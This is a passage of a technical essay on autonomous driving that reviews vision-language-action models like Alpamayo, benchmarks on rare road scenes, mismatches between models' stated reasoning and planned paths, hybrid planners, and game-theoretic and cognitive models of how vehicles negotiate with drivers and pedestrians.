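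A second network, with 2.3 billion parameters, produces the path. It uses flow matching to turn random numbers into driving actions in ten steps. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that training mixes a recorded human action *a* with random noise *ε* to give (1 − *t*)*ε* + *ta*, where *t* is between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the change that leads from the noise to the human's action. On the road, it applies a tenth of the predicted change at each step and ends with 64 positions covering the next 6.4 seconds.

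This second network has access to both the explanation and the language model's internal representation of the images, so the explanation can influence the path without determining it.

Generating the text takes up most of the total time, 78.5% in *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). The delay also depends heavily on the hardware. On a high-end workstation graphics card, it is 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels about a metre. In *Patronus*, Pal (2026) ran a compressed version of Alpamayo 1.5 on a consumer graphics card, and each answer took 8.4 to 24 seconds, with a median of about 11. In 11 seconds, the same car would travel about 120 metres, and the planned path, which covers only 6.4 seconds, would already be out of date.

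The newer Alpamayo 2 Super has a language model with 32 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. A model this large is hard to run quickly enough in a car. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents large models as a foundation for developing ones that fit within a car's computing and latency limits.

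A small model can drive well in simulation. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that a camera-only network with 68 million parameters, less than 1% of Alpamayo's size, outperformed Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim, Nvidia's own closed-loop simulator. Training the network took less than a day on eight processors. Nvidia used 80,000 hours of driving data to train Alpamayo 1. The result doesn't show which model would handle a burning car better, so the case for general knowledge has to rest on tests with rare scenes.

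### Scores on rare scenes

KITScenes LongTail, first released in March 2026, is a test of this kind. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026, *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*) recorded 1,000 nine-second scenes in south-western Germany over two years. The scenes include accidents, road closures, roadworks, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. The researchers used 400 of the scenes to test models that had not trained on the dataset.

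Each scene comes with an instruction, such as to overtake a truck, and three reference paths. A plan that resembles the human driver's path scores up to 10. The right manoeuvre at the wrong speed scores up to 7, and a reasonable path that ignores the instruction scores up to 4. Leaving the road scores 1, and crashing scores 0. A plan that doesn't closely match any reference path usually scores 3.5, minus a deduction if it is jerky or winding.

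Three older models without written reasoning averaged 2.74, 3.29 and 3.52. Of the four driving models with reasoning, OneVL, Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 did better than all three, but AutoVLA did worse than two of the older models. Even the highest average, Alpamayo 2's 5.06, was low. Its median was 3.5, so its typical plan did not closely match any of the reference paths.

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. But the models also differ in size and training data, and the written reasoning itself seems to have contributed little. When the researchers removed it, the scores hardly changed:

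| Model | Average score | Score without reasoning | Plans that matched all the stated actions | Disagreements in which the stated actions scored better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 | 29% | 86% |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 | 39% | 80% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 | 16% | 46% |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 | 14% | 38% |

OneVL's path depends on internal numerical codes rather than its written text, so the researchers removed those codes. The Alpamayo models' lead may come from their general training or from more and better driving data, and the test can't separate the two. The test is also open-loop, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.59 with closed-loop driving scores in a comparison on simulated drives.

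### Paths that depart from the stated reasoning

The last two columns of the table come from comparing each model's text with the path it planned. A model might generate text about slowing down and steering slightly left for a closed lane, but plan a path straight ahead at the same speed.

To count such mismatches, Wagner and colleagues split the five-second plan into the first three seconds and the last two. Simple rules assigned a steering action and a speed action to each part of the path. A small language model converted the matching parts of the text into lists of numbers, and the researchers assigned each list to the action whose reference description had the most similar numbers. They could then compare the path with the text four times per scene. The method was reliable when descriptions of the same action were reworded, scoring an average of 0.95 out of 1 across English, Spanish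 and Chinese.

Across ten models, including six built for robotics or general use, all four actions matched in 3% to 50% of scenes. Requiring all four to match is a strict test. Alpamayo 2's individual actions matched 56% of the time, so if matches were independent, all four would match in only about 10% of scenes. The method also always picks the closest action, so an explanation that mentions only braking could count as a mismatch in steering. Even so, 56% is poor for text that is supposed to explain the path.

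The researchers then tested whether the text or the path was better. They extracted the actions from the text and used a simple model of the car's motion to convert them into a new path. This improved the average score of eight of the ten models, by as much as 1.34 points. The exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and 2, whose original paths were better than their stated actions. Coarse commands such as "decelerate" limit this approach, since even the human drivers' actions scored only 5.93 after the same conversion.

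In ReactBench-AD, by contrast, the Alpamayo models' text was usually right about slowing for a pedestrian, but their planned braking was too weak. The planned path can therefore be better than the text on average but worse in an emergency, so a developer can't simply trust one over the other.

The explanations are also weak evidence of why a car did something. When Wagner and colleagues made the Alpamayo models' text so random that it was nonsense, the paths got only moderately worse. *VLADriveBench* (2026) notes that version 1.5 had undergone reinforcement learning to align its reasoning with its actions, yet it was among the least consistent models in KITScenes. An investigator who read its explanation after a crash could get a sensible account of the scene that had little to do with the car's movement.

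Giving a model correct hints in words doesn't reliably help either. *CLAP* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added hints such as a warning of roadworks ahead and an instruction to slow down. In difficult scenes, the hints increased the average path error by 4% for the model Alpamayo 1.5 and by 22% for the model DriveVLA-W0.

### Fast and slow planners

One response to the delay is to use slow reasoning only when the car needs it. Dual-process theory in psychology distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Several driving systems copy this division, although the slow part doesn't have to be a language model.

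*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) uses the neural network TransFuser++ for routine driving. A separate program checks the network's planned path using traffic rules, some of which override others. For example, the car has the right of way at a junction by default, but a higher-priority rule removes it if an emergency vehicle is approaching. The program converts the results into a risk map and finds the highest risk along the planned path.

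If that value exceeds a threshold, a conventional planner takes over. It uses model predictive control, which calculates the lowest-risk path the car can physically follow over the next few seconds and recalculates it as the scene changes. Because the switch depends on the risk of a particular path, it can reject a bad plan even when the network's confidence is high. Most of the alarms discussed earlier respond to unfamiliar input instead.

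Janssen and colleagues tested the system in CARLA with a car or an ambulance running a red light. They varied the junction, the other vehicle's speed and the distance at which the event began, for a total of 160 runs. Collisions with the other vehicle fell from 48 with TransFuser++ alone to 5 with the full system, which they report as an 89% reduction. But in seven runs, all at the same junction, the conventional planner called for a sharper turn than the car could make, and the car hit a tree or a fence. TransFuser++ alone had no crashes of that kind. Counting both kinds of crash, the reduction is closer to 75%.

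The test covered only one type of event, and the rules already included emergency vehicles. The program received some exact data from the simulator, including other vehicles' speeds and which ones were ambulances. It also ran slower than real time. A newer network, TFv6, had no second planner and had eight collisions, all with vehicles. A better fast system therefore did at least as well in this test.

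Pal's system uses a language-based model, Alpamayo 1.5, as its slow part. A conventional planner generates up to six options and rejects unsafe ones, and Alpamayo chooses from the rest while the car keeps driving. In 36 simulated episodes, the car followed the default lane-keeping option 91% of the time and spent 23% of the time waiting for a plan to get out of a deadlock. The final check on Alpamayo's unusual requests never operated, because the software had already converted each request into one of the approved options. Restricting Alpamayo to these options limits the harm a wrong explanation can do, but it also prevents Alpamayo from choosing manoeuvres that the conventional planner doesn't offer.

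### Rules that correct perception

General knowledge can also be written as rules, which people can read and test one at a time. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses rules about what other drivers are doing to correct a car's perception. If the vehicle in front has stopped at a junction, the light is probably red, even if the camera network has missed it. If several cars leave a lane at the same place and no junction is nearby, something is probably blocking that lane.

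In CARLA, these rules raised the share of red lights recognised from 14% to 99% in the best case, a rainy town, but only from 8% to 21% in the worst. A good detector would start well above these levels, leaving far less room for improvement.

In another test, the rules detected a stopped vehicle in every frame, compared with 23% to 93% of frames for the camera network alone. Every frame contained an obstruction, however, so a program that always reported one would have done equally well. A test with animals on the road is more informative. The network had never trained on animals and missed them all. When the system applied the rules in cases where the network's uncertainty was high, it found 29% of the animals in one town and 33% in another, with no false alarms.

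These rules rely on the behaviour of nearby cars, so they can't help on an empty road. That behaviour can also mislead, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warned. A vision-language-action model might in principle cope with a case nobody wrote a rule for. But with rules, the correction follows from the stated reason, which isn't true of Alpamayo's explanations.

### Training on generated scenes

A model can train on more rare scenes beforehand instead of reasoning about them on the road. *OpenLongTail* starts with real events recorded by a single front camera, such as a dashcam. Models like Alpamayo need several views, so the program estimates how the camera moved and generates video only for the missing side and rear cameras.

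The researchers trained Alpamayo-R1 further and tested it in closed-loop simulation:

| Additional training data | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random driving examples | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| The same, plus rare events with all camera views recorded | 0.764 | 0% |
| The same, plus rare events with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |

Generated views worked nearly as well as recorded ones, which is useful because ordinary dashcams are common. But most of the improvement came from the random examples, before the researchers added any rare events. The test was also small. The paper mentions 53 events, but judging by the percentages, the results seem to cover only about 18, so the fall from 11.1% to zero may represent just two events.

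World models generate the scene itself. Pal describes Nvidia's OmniDreams, now called Cosmos-Dreams, which generates the next camera images from the state of a simulation and the car's latest action. A driving model can therefore practise recovering from its own mistakes. World models can also simulate encounters that nobody could safely stage often enough on a public road, such as the wrong-way driver in Waymo's simulation.

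However, someone had to think of a wrong-way driver before asking for one. A generator can vary the speed, weather and street of a known danger, but a developer who has never considered a roadworker holding a stop sign is unlikely to request that scene. Starting from real video partly avoids this problem, because a dashcam can record an event that no designer imagined. Pal proposes to recreate in simulation the situations that the system fails to handle, vary them, and keep a correction only if the new run ends safely. That part is still under development.

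Tests on generated images can also give misleading results. Zhu and colleagues used an image editor to add rain and dusk to their training scenes. In difficult scenes edited in the same way, the average path error fell from 1.88 to 1.29 metres. This was lower than the 1.41 metres in the original conditions, so the model may have learned something about the editor's style as well as about rain.

### Patches for trouble spots

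*CLAP* proposes correcting a model one place at a time. Some failures recur at the same junction or roadworks, and fixing them only requires the car to drive that stretch of road well. Zhu and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and add a patch, a short sequence of learned numbers placed between the camera images and the instructions in the model's input. In their plan, cars would send recordings of difficult moments to a central server, which would train a patch and send it to other cars approaching the same place.

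The model represents difficult and ordinary moments at the same place similarly, so a patch for the difficult ones can easily make it perform worse in the ordinary ones. The method therefore first finds a direction in the model's internal representations that separates the two. It then trains the patch to move difficult cases along that direction, with a penalty for any change to ordinary ones.

At 42 trouble spots in recorded driving, patches reduced the average path error in difficult moments by 33% for ReCogDrive, 24% for Alpamayo 1.5 and 15% for DriveVLA-W0. Ordinary driving at the same places became slightly more accurate. An earlier trial tested a simpler kind of patch at four places. Using a separate patch for each place cut the error by 17%. A single shared patch cut it by only 10%, despite having about four times as much training data, and made ordinary driving worse.

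These are open-loop results, and a path closer to the human driver's isn't always safer, as the fallen motorcyclist example showed. The patches also depend on recordings from the same place. They might suit a confusing junction that stays the same for years, but the first cars to reach a lane closure set up that morning would have no patch for it.

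## Why predicting other road users is not enough

Most of the methods described so far help a car understand an unusual scene, but they help less in an encounter like the one beside the delivery van, where the oncoming driver's decision depends partly on what the robotaxi does.

The simplest planner predicts the paths of other road users and then looks for a gap between those paths. This works on a quiet street, but in dense traffic it can leave the car stuck even if every prediction is correct.

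### The freezing robot problem

Suppose a robotaxi needs a crosswalk to stay clear for τ = 6 seconds so it can turn across it. If pedestrians arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, and the car treats their paths as fixed, its average wait is (e^(λτ) − 1)/λ − τ seconds.

| Pedestrians per minute | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4 seconds |
| 30 | 32 seconds |
| 60 | 6.6 minutes |

Knowing every arrival time in advance wouldn't shorten the wait, because the car still needs a six-second gap.

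*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) used the term "freezing robot problem" for what happens when a robot's surroundings become so complex that its planner classifies every way forward as unsafe. Engineers had mostly blamed poor prediction, since uncertainty about where each person will be grows until it covers all the free space. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that perfect prediction doesn't solve the problem. The proof assumes that the robot has everyone's exact path and picks the route with the lowest total penalty for length and collisions. Each additional person takes up more of a fixed area, so the lowest available penalty keeps rising as the crowd grows, and uncertainty raises it further.

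A robot with this problem may also make needless detours. In one cafeteria run, a robot that didn't expect anyone to make room for it swerved away from the crowd and hit a wall. The people around it were passing between one another, because people in crowds adjust their paths to let others through. A forecast that leaves out the robot's influence misses those adjustments. But Trautman also warns that a robot would be dangerously aggressive if it assumed everyone would give way to whatever path it chose.

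Trautman's solution treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts all the paths together:

p(all paths) ∝ ∏ p(each path alone) × ∏ [1 − α·exp(−d²/2h²)]

The second product has a factor for every pair at every moment. In this factor, d is the distance between the two, h is the closest distance at which people normally pass each other, and α is how strongly they avoid each other. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if two people occupy the same spot, 0.40 at distance h and 0.99 at three times h. The most probable combination of paths is therefore usually one in which everyone gives way a little, and the robot follows its own path in that combination. If somebody keeps walking straight ahead, the new observations outweigh the expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes around them.

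Trautman tested the idea in 488 robot runs in a Caltech dining hall. According to *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. At densities approaching 0.8 people per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as a person steering the robot remotely. The robots were slow and moved among people on foot, so the result supports the principle of planning for cooperation more than any particular car design.

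Joint planning also takes a lot of computation. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, estimates that covering the possibilities takes on the order of 2^(2nT) samples for n agents and T steps ahead. That is about a million samples for two agents and five steps, but about 10^30 for five agents and ten steps, so practical systems have to approximate.

### Who goes first

In the van example, the robotaxi should go if the oncoming driver will yield. She will yield if she expects the robotaxi to go, which depends on what she thinks it predicts she will do. Each side's prediction therefore includes a prediction of the other's, and this nesting has no natural end.

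Game theory deals with this regress by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone. The game of chicken is a simple model of the encounter. In this table, the robotaxi's payoff comes first:

| | Driver goes | Driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi goes | −100, −100 | 1, 0 |
| Robotaxi yields | 0, 1 | −1, −1 |

In two equilibria, one side goes and the other yields, but the payoffs don't determine which side should go. The third equilibrium is mixed, meaning each side chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If the driver goes with probability p, the robotaxi gets 1 − 101p on average by going and p − 1 by yielding. These are equal when p = 2/102, or about 2%. By symmetry, the robotaxi also goes about 2% of the time, so both wait about 96% of the time.

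Raising the penalty for a collision from 100 to 1,000 increases the waiting, so that both sides wait 99.6% of the time. Simulated drivers can also deadlock at an intersection, as the later section on active inference describes.

Real drivers usually avoid this because their situations differ in some way. In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Yang, Chang and colleagues asked 50 drivers in New York what determines whether they yield. Forty-six mentioned who arrived first, 36 where the other car was turning, and 30 its approach speed. Only four mentioned the legal rule that the car on the right goes first when two cars arrive at about the same time. Most thought priority depended on who was turning. A robotaxi that relies on the legal rule may therefore expect to go first when the other driver expects the same.

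Traffic law doesn't always determine how drivers should interact. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of changing lanes in congested traffic, where the law forbids a collision but doesn't specify how drivers should make a gap. One driver can resolve this by moving first, because once one car has clearly started, the other does better by yielding. Drivers may also make the choice they would have agreed on if they could talk. This is called virtual bargaining, and the next section covers it.

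### Planning around the other driver's response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, end the regress by assuming an order of play. The car chooses a plan, and the human responds to it. Two nested calculations describe this:

- The driver's response to a plan u_R is u_H*(u_R) = the action u_H that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H).
- The car's choice is the plan u_R that maximises R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R)).

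R_H and R_R are the rewards of the human and the car (the robot). The human's reward is a weighted sum of features such as the distance to other cars and to the edge of the road. The researchers learn the weights from people's driving in a simulator, using inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding the reward that best explains someone's behaviour. The car uses model predictive control to recalculate its plan at every step.

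A car that models how other drivers will respond to its actions can consider manoeuvres that a gap-finding planner would reject. Sadigh and colleagues show the difference in a lane change. A car that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind, while one that models the driver's response merges ahead because it predicts that the driver will brake. At a four-way stop, their planner made the car back up slightly so that the human would go first. Nobody had programmed reversing as a signal; the planner selected it because it changed the human's predicted response.

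Game theorists call this a leader–follower or Stackelberg game. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh describes it as an approximation to the full two-player game. In the chicken example, this approximation makes the car assertive. It always goes, because the driver's best response is then to yield, and the car gets 1. If the car yielded, the driver would go and the car would get 0.

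Going is safe only if the driver has noticed the car and responds as the model predicts. Suppose she is distracted and will drive on with probability q. Going is then worth 1 − 101q on average, so the car should yield if q is above about 1%. Few forecasts of human attention are accurate enough to show that q is lower than that.

A later version of the method, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, has the car test the driver's response. It may inch into a junction to find out whether the other driver slows down. The planner gives the car a reward for reducing its uncertainty, in addition to the reward for making progress:

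reward = H(belief before) − H(belief after) + λ × progress

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and λ is the weight given to progress. If the car starts with a 50% belief that the driver is attentive and a small movement raises that belief to 90%, its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits. In the paper's experiments, this active approach estimated drivers' characteristics significantly better than passive observation.

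Early evidence from real people was limited. The 2016 user study had eight participants, who drove in a simulator that showed the road from above. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) tested the controller more thoroughly. Twenty people in virtual-reality headsets drove a freeway merge, sometimes against another participant and sometimes against the controller. The researchers told participants they would always meet another human.

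Collisions occurred in about 3% of trials with the controller and 1% of trials between humans, a difference that was not statistically significant. But participants spent longer watching the automated car and felt safe less often at the end of the merge. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, though nobody had told them that colour marked the automated cars. One wrote that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do".

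Scarì and colleagues had to adjust the controller for their simulator, including the weights in its reward, and those changes may have caused some of the awkwardness. Still, the result exposes a weakness in the leader–follower assumption, under which the human knows the car's plan and responds to it. These drivers often couldn't tell what the plan was.

### Estimating how considerate a driver is

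Drivers also differ in how readily they give way. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, represent this with social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how much people weigh others' interests against their own. It takes the form of an angle φ:

utility = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

When the angle φ is 0°, a driver considers only their own reward. At 45°, both rewards count equally, and at a negative angle the driver gains from the other's loss. Suppose that letting a car merge lowers a driver's reward by 1 unit and raises the merging driver's by 2. The driver makes room if 2 sin(φ) is greater than cos(φ), which is true when φ is above about 27°. A self-driving car can estimate the angle from a driver's movements and use it to predict what the driver will do next.

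Schwarting and colleagues demonstrated this in simulated merges and left turns across oncoming traffic. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* also reports a test on NGSIM, a set of recordings of human traffic, in which including the angle reduced errors in predicted paths by 25%. This is evidence that drivers' consideration for others helps explain their movements, but it doesn't show how those drivers would have responded to a robotaxi.

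The estimate can also be wrong because a driver who doesn't slow down may be selfish or may not have seen the other car, and the two look alike at first. The difference matters for safety because edging forward might persuade a selfish driver to yield but would not stop one who isn't looking.

Consideration doesn't settle who goes first, either. If both sides in the chicken example have an angle of 45°, each cares equally about the two payoffs, but there are still two equilibria in which one side goes and the other waits. In the mixed equilibrium, each side now waits 97% of the time, slightly more than when they were selfish, so two considerate drivers can keep waiting for each other indefinitely.

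### Predicting everyone together

A third approach learns directly from recordings how road users' movements are connected. Suppose two cars meet from opposite directions at a narrow gap, and each goes first half the time. Separate forecasts give each car a 50% chance of going. Multiplying them implies a 25% chance that both go and a 25% chance that both wait, even if neither ever happens. A joint forecast assigns 50% to each of the two real outcomes.

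One common method builds this forecast in short steps:

p(all movements | scene) = ∏ p(next movement of each road user | everyone's movements so far, scene)

The product covers all road users and time steps. If one car slows in the first step, the network can predict that the other is more likely to speed up in the next. The networks in Waymo's 2025 scaling study also forecast road users jointly, but the study doesn't show how much this contributed to their accuracy.

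A joint forecast can mislead a planner about the effects of its own actions. In recordings, a human driver often pulls out after the other car has begun to slow, so the two usually occur together. When the network is given that the robotaxi pulls out, it may therefore predict that the other car will yield, although in the recordings the yielding came first. Pulling out would then predict yielding without causing it, like the dashboard light that predicted braking. A planner using this prediction would make the error Trautman warned about by planning as if others will give way to any path it chooses.

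Training in closed-loop simulation can expose this mistake if the simulated drivers don't always yield. Schumann and colleagues found that the planner also needs a new forecast for each plan it considers, which takes extra computing.

### Mistimed stops on real streets

Barry Brown of Stockholm University has filmed self-driving cars in the United States, including at the four-way stops common in San Francisco. The university's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* describes a recurring problem in which the car stops and takes a long time to decide whether to go. When it finally moves, another car sometimes starts at the same moment, so it stops again. The other driver can't tell whether the self-driving car is going or waiting.

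This is close to the deadlock in the chicken example, and slow decisions probably make it worse. Human drivers respond almost at once to a slight movement or a small drop in speed. By the time a slower self-driving car responds to a driver who is letting it go first, that driver may have given up waiting and started moving.

Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University, who works with Brown, found related problems by riding on self-driving shuttle buses and filming them from several angles. The buses sometimes stopped suddenly, which confused and frustrated people nearby. Pelikan argues that a vehicle also needs to recognise when someone is making room for it and then accelerate quickly enough to use the space. Even a stop that seems cautious is a signal that other people have to interpret.

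Video studies are good at showing how an encounter goes wrong, but they don't measure how often this happens. Scarì and colleagues note that these studies' focus on individual cases makes it hard to evaluate a system overall. In a controlled comparison by Yang and colleagues, 50 participants drove in virtual reality through junctions without traffic lights and met three kinds of automated car. The first was designed to yield, the second never yielded, and the third responded to the participant using a network trained on encounters between human drivers.

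The yielding car caused the most hesitation. The responsive and never-yielding cars caused about the same small amount of hesitation, but participants found the never-yielding car the most stressful and the responsive car the least. Twenty participants called the never-yielding car aggressive. A clear intention therefore seems to help drivers decide, while a familiar response makes the encounter more comfortable.

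The yielding car's ambiguity may have been more of a problem than its caution. It slowed down, then crept towards the junction at a constant speed without making a definite stop. One participant couldn't tell whether it would wait or slowly pass through. Another compared it with Waymo cars in San Francisco and recalled standoffs of up to 30 seconds that usually ended when the participant went first. This is one person's recollection, but it fits Brown's description of cars that wait too long at junctions.

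### Whether people exploit cautious cars

If a robotaxi always gives way, other people have a reason not to give way to it. In 2018, urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball used the game of chicken to argue that pedestrians could step in front of self-driving cars with little fear, because the cars would reliably stop. That would make streets easier to cross, but it could make the cars so slow in busy areas that few people would want to ride in them.

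The argument follows from the payoffs in the earlier table. Against a car that always yields, a pedestrian earns 1 by going and −1 by waiting. But if the car goes more than about 2% of the time, waiting is better. Human drivers create that risk without trying, because they are sometimes distracted or angry. An operator can't responsibly recreate it by programming a robotaxi to hit 2% of the people who step in front of it.

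However, payoffs on the road include more than time and injury. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* points out that people exploit a cautious car only if the gain outweighs the drawbacks of breaking social rules. Bystanders who follow the rules and police who enforce them can increase those drawbacks, while seeing others break the rules may reduce them. A pedestrian may also doubt that the car has detected them, or that the car behind it will stop in time.

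There is little evidence on how often people exploit the caution of self-driving cars. Technical University of Munich notes that some studies suggest people could exploit these cars, but that doesn't show how often they do. The simulator studies from 2025 had mixed results. In the merging experiment, all 13 participants who noticed a difference between the cars said it affected their driving. Five took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead, and seven became more cautious. Several of them found the car they were responding to aggressive or unpredictable, so the experiment doesn't directly test how people treat a timid one. People can exploit a car's caution only if they can predict its behavior, and some participants in Yang and colleagues' study waited for the yielding car because they couldn't tell what it would do.

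A better test would be to count how often people cut in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars at the same junctions, before and after an operator makes its cars more assertive. The count would have to separate deliberate exploitation from people simply taking their right of way, and from cases like the San Francisco standoffs, where a driver goes first because the robotaxi hasn't moved.

An operator can make its cars more assertive without making them threatening. A robotaxi that starts promptly when its turn comes and keeps moving gives others less time to cut in, and it can still brake if somebody does. But a car that is quicker to take gaps will also take some that other drivers did not mean to leave for it, as when a Waymo car tried to pass a police car on Interstate 280.

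## Cognitive models of how drivers and pedestrians negotiate

To tell whether someone has deliberately left a gap in traffic, a human driver often works out what that person can see, where they want to go and whether they have noticed anyone waiting. Computational cognitive scientists turn such judgements into models that calculate, step by step, how a person perceives a scene, infers what others intend and decides what to do.

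A network trained on recordings has few examples to learn from in situations that are rarely recorded. A cognitive model is based on factors that should vary less between situations, such as the limits of human eyesight, the time people need to react, and their wish to cross a road quickly and unhurt. If the model represents these factors correctly, it may still be accurate in a situation that no recording contains.

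### Inferring a driver's goal from movement

A planner starts with a goal and finds a sensible path to it. Inverse planning starts with the observed path and asks which goal would make it sensible. Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, built a driving system called IGP2 on this idea. For each goal G that another car might have, the system calculates:

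P(G | movement) ∝ P(G) × exp(r_observed − r_best)

r_best is the reward for the best trip to G from the place where the system first detected the car. r_observed is the reward for doing what the car has done so far and then driving to G as well as possible. The rewards reflect travel time, comfort and distance from the car ahead. If the observed movement was a poor way to reach G, r_observed is much lower than r_best, and G becomes unlikely.

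Suppose a robotaxi is waiting to join a road, and a car on that road slows as it nears the junction. Suppose also that the reward is minus the travel time in seconds, and that all three goals start out equally likely.

| Possible goal of the other car | Time lost by slowing | Probability after slowing | Time lost by stopping | Probability after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight on | 2 s | 10% | 5 s | 1% |
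| Turn without crossing the oncoming lane | 1 s | 28% | 4 s | 2% |
| Turn across the oncoming lane | 0.2 s | 62% | 0.2 s | 97% |

After the car slows, the three weights are e^(−2), e^(−1) and e^(−0.2), or 0.14, 0.37 and 0.82. Dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities. A driver who has to wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic anyway loses almost nothing by stopping, so a full stop makes it nearly certain that the driver intends that turn. The robotaxi can then predict that the car will stay put until the oncoming traffic has passed, and pull out in the meantime.

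IGP2 did this in simulation. Across 100 versions of such a junction, it took an average of 7.2 seconds to get through. A planner that predicted that other cars would keep their speed took 9.8 seconds, and one that always gave way to cars with priority took 12.9. A variant of IGP2 that considered only the most probable goal was slightly faster in some scenarios. But in tests where a simulated car slowed down and then suddenly drove on, that variant collided in 2–3% of runs. The full system had no collisions, because it also planned for the less likely goals.

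The test favoured IGP2 because the simulated drivers chose from the same list of manoeuvres the system used to interpret them. Real drivers also stop for reasons the list doesn't cover, such as a pedestrian the robotaxi can't see. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2022) describes a successor called GOFI, which estimates the probability of hidden objects as well as of goals.

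However, knowing the goals doesn't always make it clear how an encounter will go. Beside the delivery van, both drivers obviously want to continue down the street, but neither knows who will go first.

### What two drivers would agree to

In *Negotiating the traffic*, Chater, Misyak and colleagues (2018) suggest that drivers solve this problem by virtual bargaining. Each driver considers what the two would agree to if they could talk, then does their part. This avoids an endless chain of predictions about predictions, because both drivers are working out one joint plan. In an article for Warwick Business School, Chater gives the example of two cars that meet on a narrow lane. If one has only a short way to reverse, both drivers can see that they would agree on that car backing up, so they don't need to discuss it.

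A virtual bargain can settle who yields in the game of chicken by using details that the payoffs omit, such as who is closer or already moving. It can also determine what a signal means. Chater and colleagues describe a British road where car A must enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction, while car C approaches slowly in that lane and switches on its left indicator. If the only turning is a side road opposite the obstruction, C needs the disputed stretch of road to reach it, so A should wait. If the only turning is a driveway before that stretch, the indicator may mean that C will turn off early and A can go. If there are both, A's driver can't be sure which turning C will take.

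A laboratory game shows how quickly people can reverse the meaning of a signal. *How could we make a social robot?* (Chater, 2023) describes an experiment in which one player knows which of three boxes hold bananas and which hold scorpions. That player can place a single token on a box to guide a partner. When both know that there is one banana, the token marks the banana. When both know that there are two, the first player typically switches at once to marking the scorpion, so that the partner can open the other two boxes. This happens even though players have a new, anonymous partner in every round. The switch is much less common when the first player knows that the partner doesn't know how many bananas there are.

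This is good evidence that people can agree on a convention without discussing it, but a box game has no speeds, no collisions and little conflict of interest. Chater and colleagues present no driving experiment, but they call for studies of human drivers and for artificial drivers that negotiate in this way, to be tested in simulation and eventually on roads.

Chater also names two theoretical problems. There is no general theory of the bargain people would reach when their interests conflict, and each side must reason only from what both of them know. The second is difficult for a robotaxi because its lidar may detect a cyclist whom an oncoming driver can't see. The robotaxi may then stop for a reason the driver can't guess, and the driver may take the stop as an offer to let them go first.

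Handing such encounters to a human wouldn't avoid the problem. Chater and colleagues argue that a car may need the skill to negotiate an encounter in order to recognise that it is difficult, much as a chess player often has to work on a position to find out that it is hard. In the Warwick article, Chater leans towards giving self-driving cars their own roads and lanes. That was too pessimistic, since robotaxis now share ordinary city streets, though the standoffs at four-way stops suggest they manage partly by waiting.

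### How evidence builds up to a decision

Even when the right move is clear, people need time to recognise it. Evidence accumulation is a model of that delay, in which noisy evidence for an action adds up until it reaches a threshold and the person acts. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, review 28 traffic studies that use it. In the basic version, the accumulated evidence D changes over a short time dt by:

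dD = v dt + σ dW

The drift v is the strength of the evidence at that moment, and σ dW is random noise. Suppose a pedestrian needs one unit of evidence that an approaching car is giving way. If gentle braking supplies half a unit per second, the decision takes two seconds on average, while firmer braking that supplies two units per second shortens this to half a second. The pedestrian then needs a moment to start moving. In real traffic the drift changes as the car approaches, and most of the reviewed models allow for this.

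Several of the studies found that accumulation explains the timing of responses better than a fixed reaction time. It also offers a way to model distraction. One model of braking matched real crashes and near-crashes better when it gave less weight to the growing image of the car ahead while the driver was looking away from the road. A planner could use this kind of model to estimate whether a driver will respond in time.

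The evidence is mixed, though. One pedestrian model, applied to new data without refitting, matched people's behaviour in fewer conditions than a model without accumulation. Most of the 28 studies tested their models only on the data used to fit them. The review also shares at least one author with each of 23 studies, so it is not an independent assessment.

### Five behaviours at a crossing

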